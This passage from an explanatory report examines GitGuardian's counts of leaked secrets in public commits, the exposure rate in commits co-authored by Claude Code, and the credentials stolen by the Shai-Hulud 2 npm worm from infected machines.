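GitGuardian's total of 28.65 million is more than 50 times as large because it counts new secrets found in public commits made during 2025, including many that no longer worked or that their owners soon deleted. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's yearly count "a vendor measurement, not a census", because the total depends on what the company's detectors recognise and how it treats duplicates.

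GitGuardian's count of secrets depends on how it filters out false alarms. It originally reported 23.77 million for 2024, then revised that to about 21 million after improving its filter and applying it to the earlier data. It reports a 34% increase in 2025 from the revised figure; the increase from the original figure would be about 21%. Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

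GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of the 2025 commits that credited Claude Code as a co-author exposed a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. For much of the year the Claude Code commits were about twice as long, which gave each one more chances to include a secret. By December the two rates were nearly the same. The comparison misses commits whose authors removed the credit.

The most useful figures for estimating reach describe what attackers found together on one machine. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that had spread through npm before the TanStack attack. The 6,943 infected machines held 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian tested them. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100. These machines had installed an infected npm package, so they may not be typical. The worm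 also did not search the folders where AI agents keep their memory.

Build runners made up 59% of the infected machines. The working credentials included 581 classic personal access tokens and 104 fine-grained ones, so the classic type, which has wider reach, was more than five times as common.
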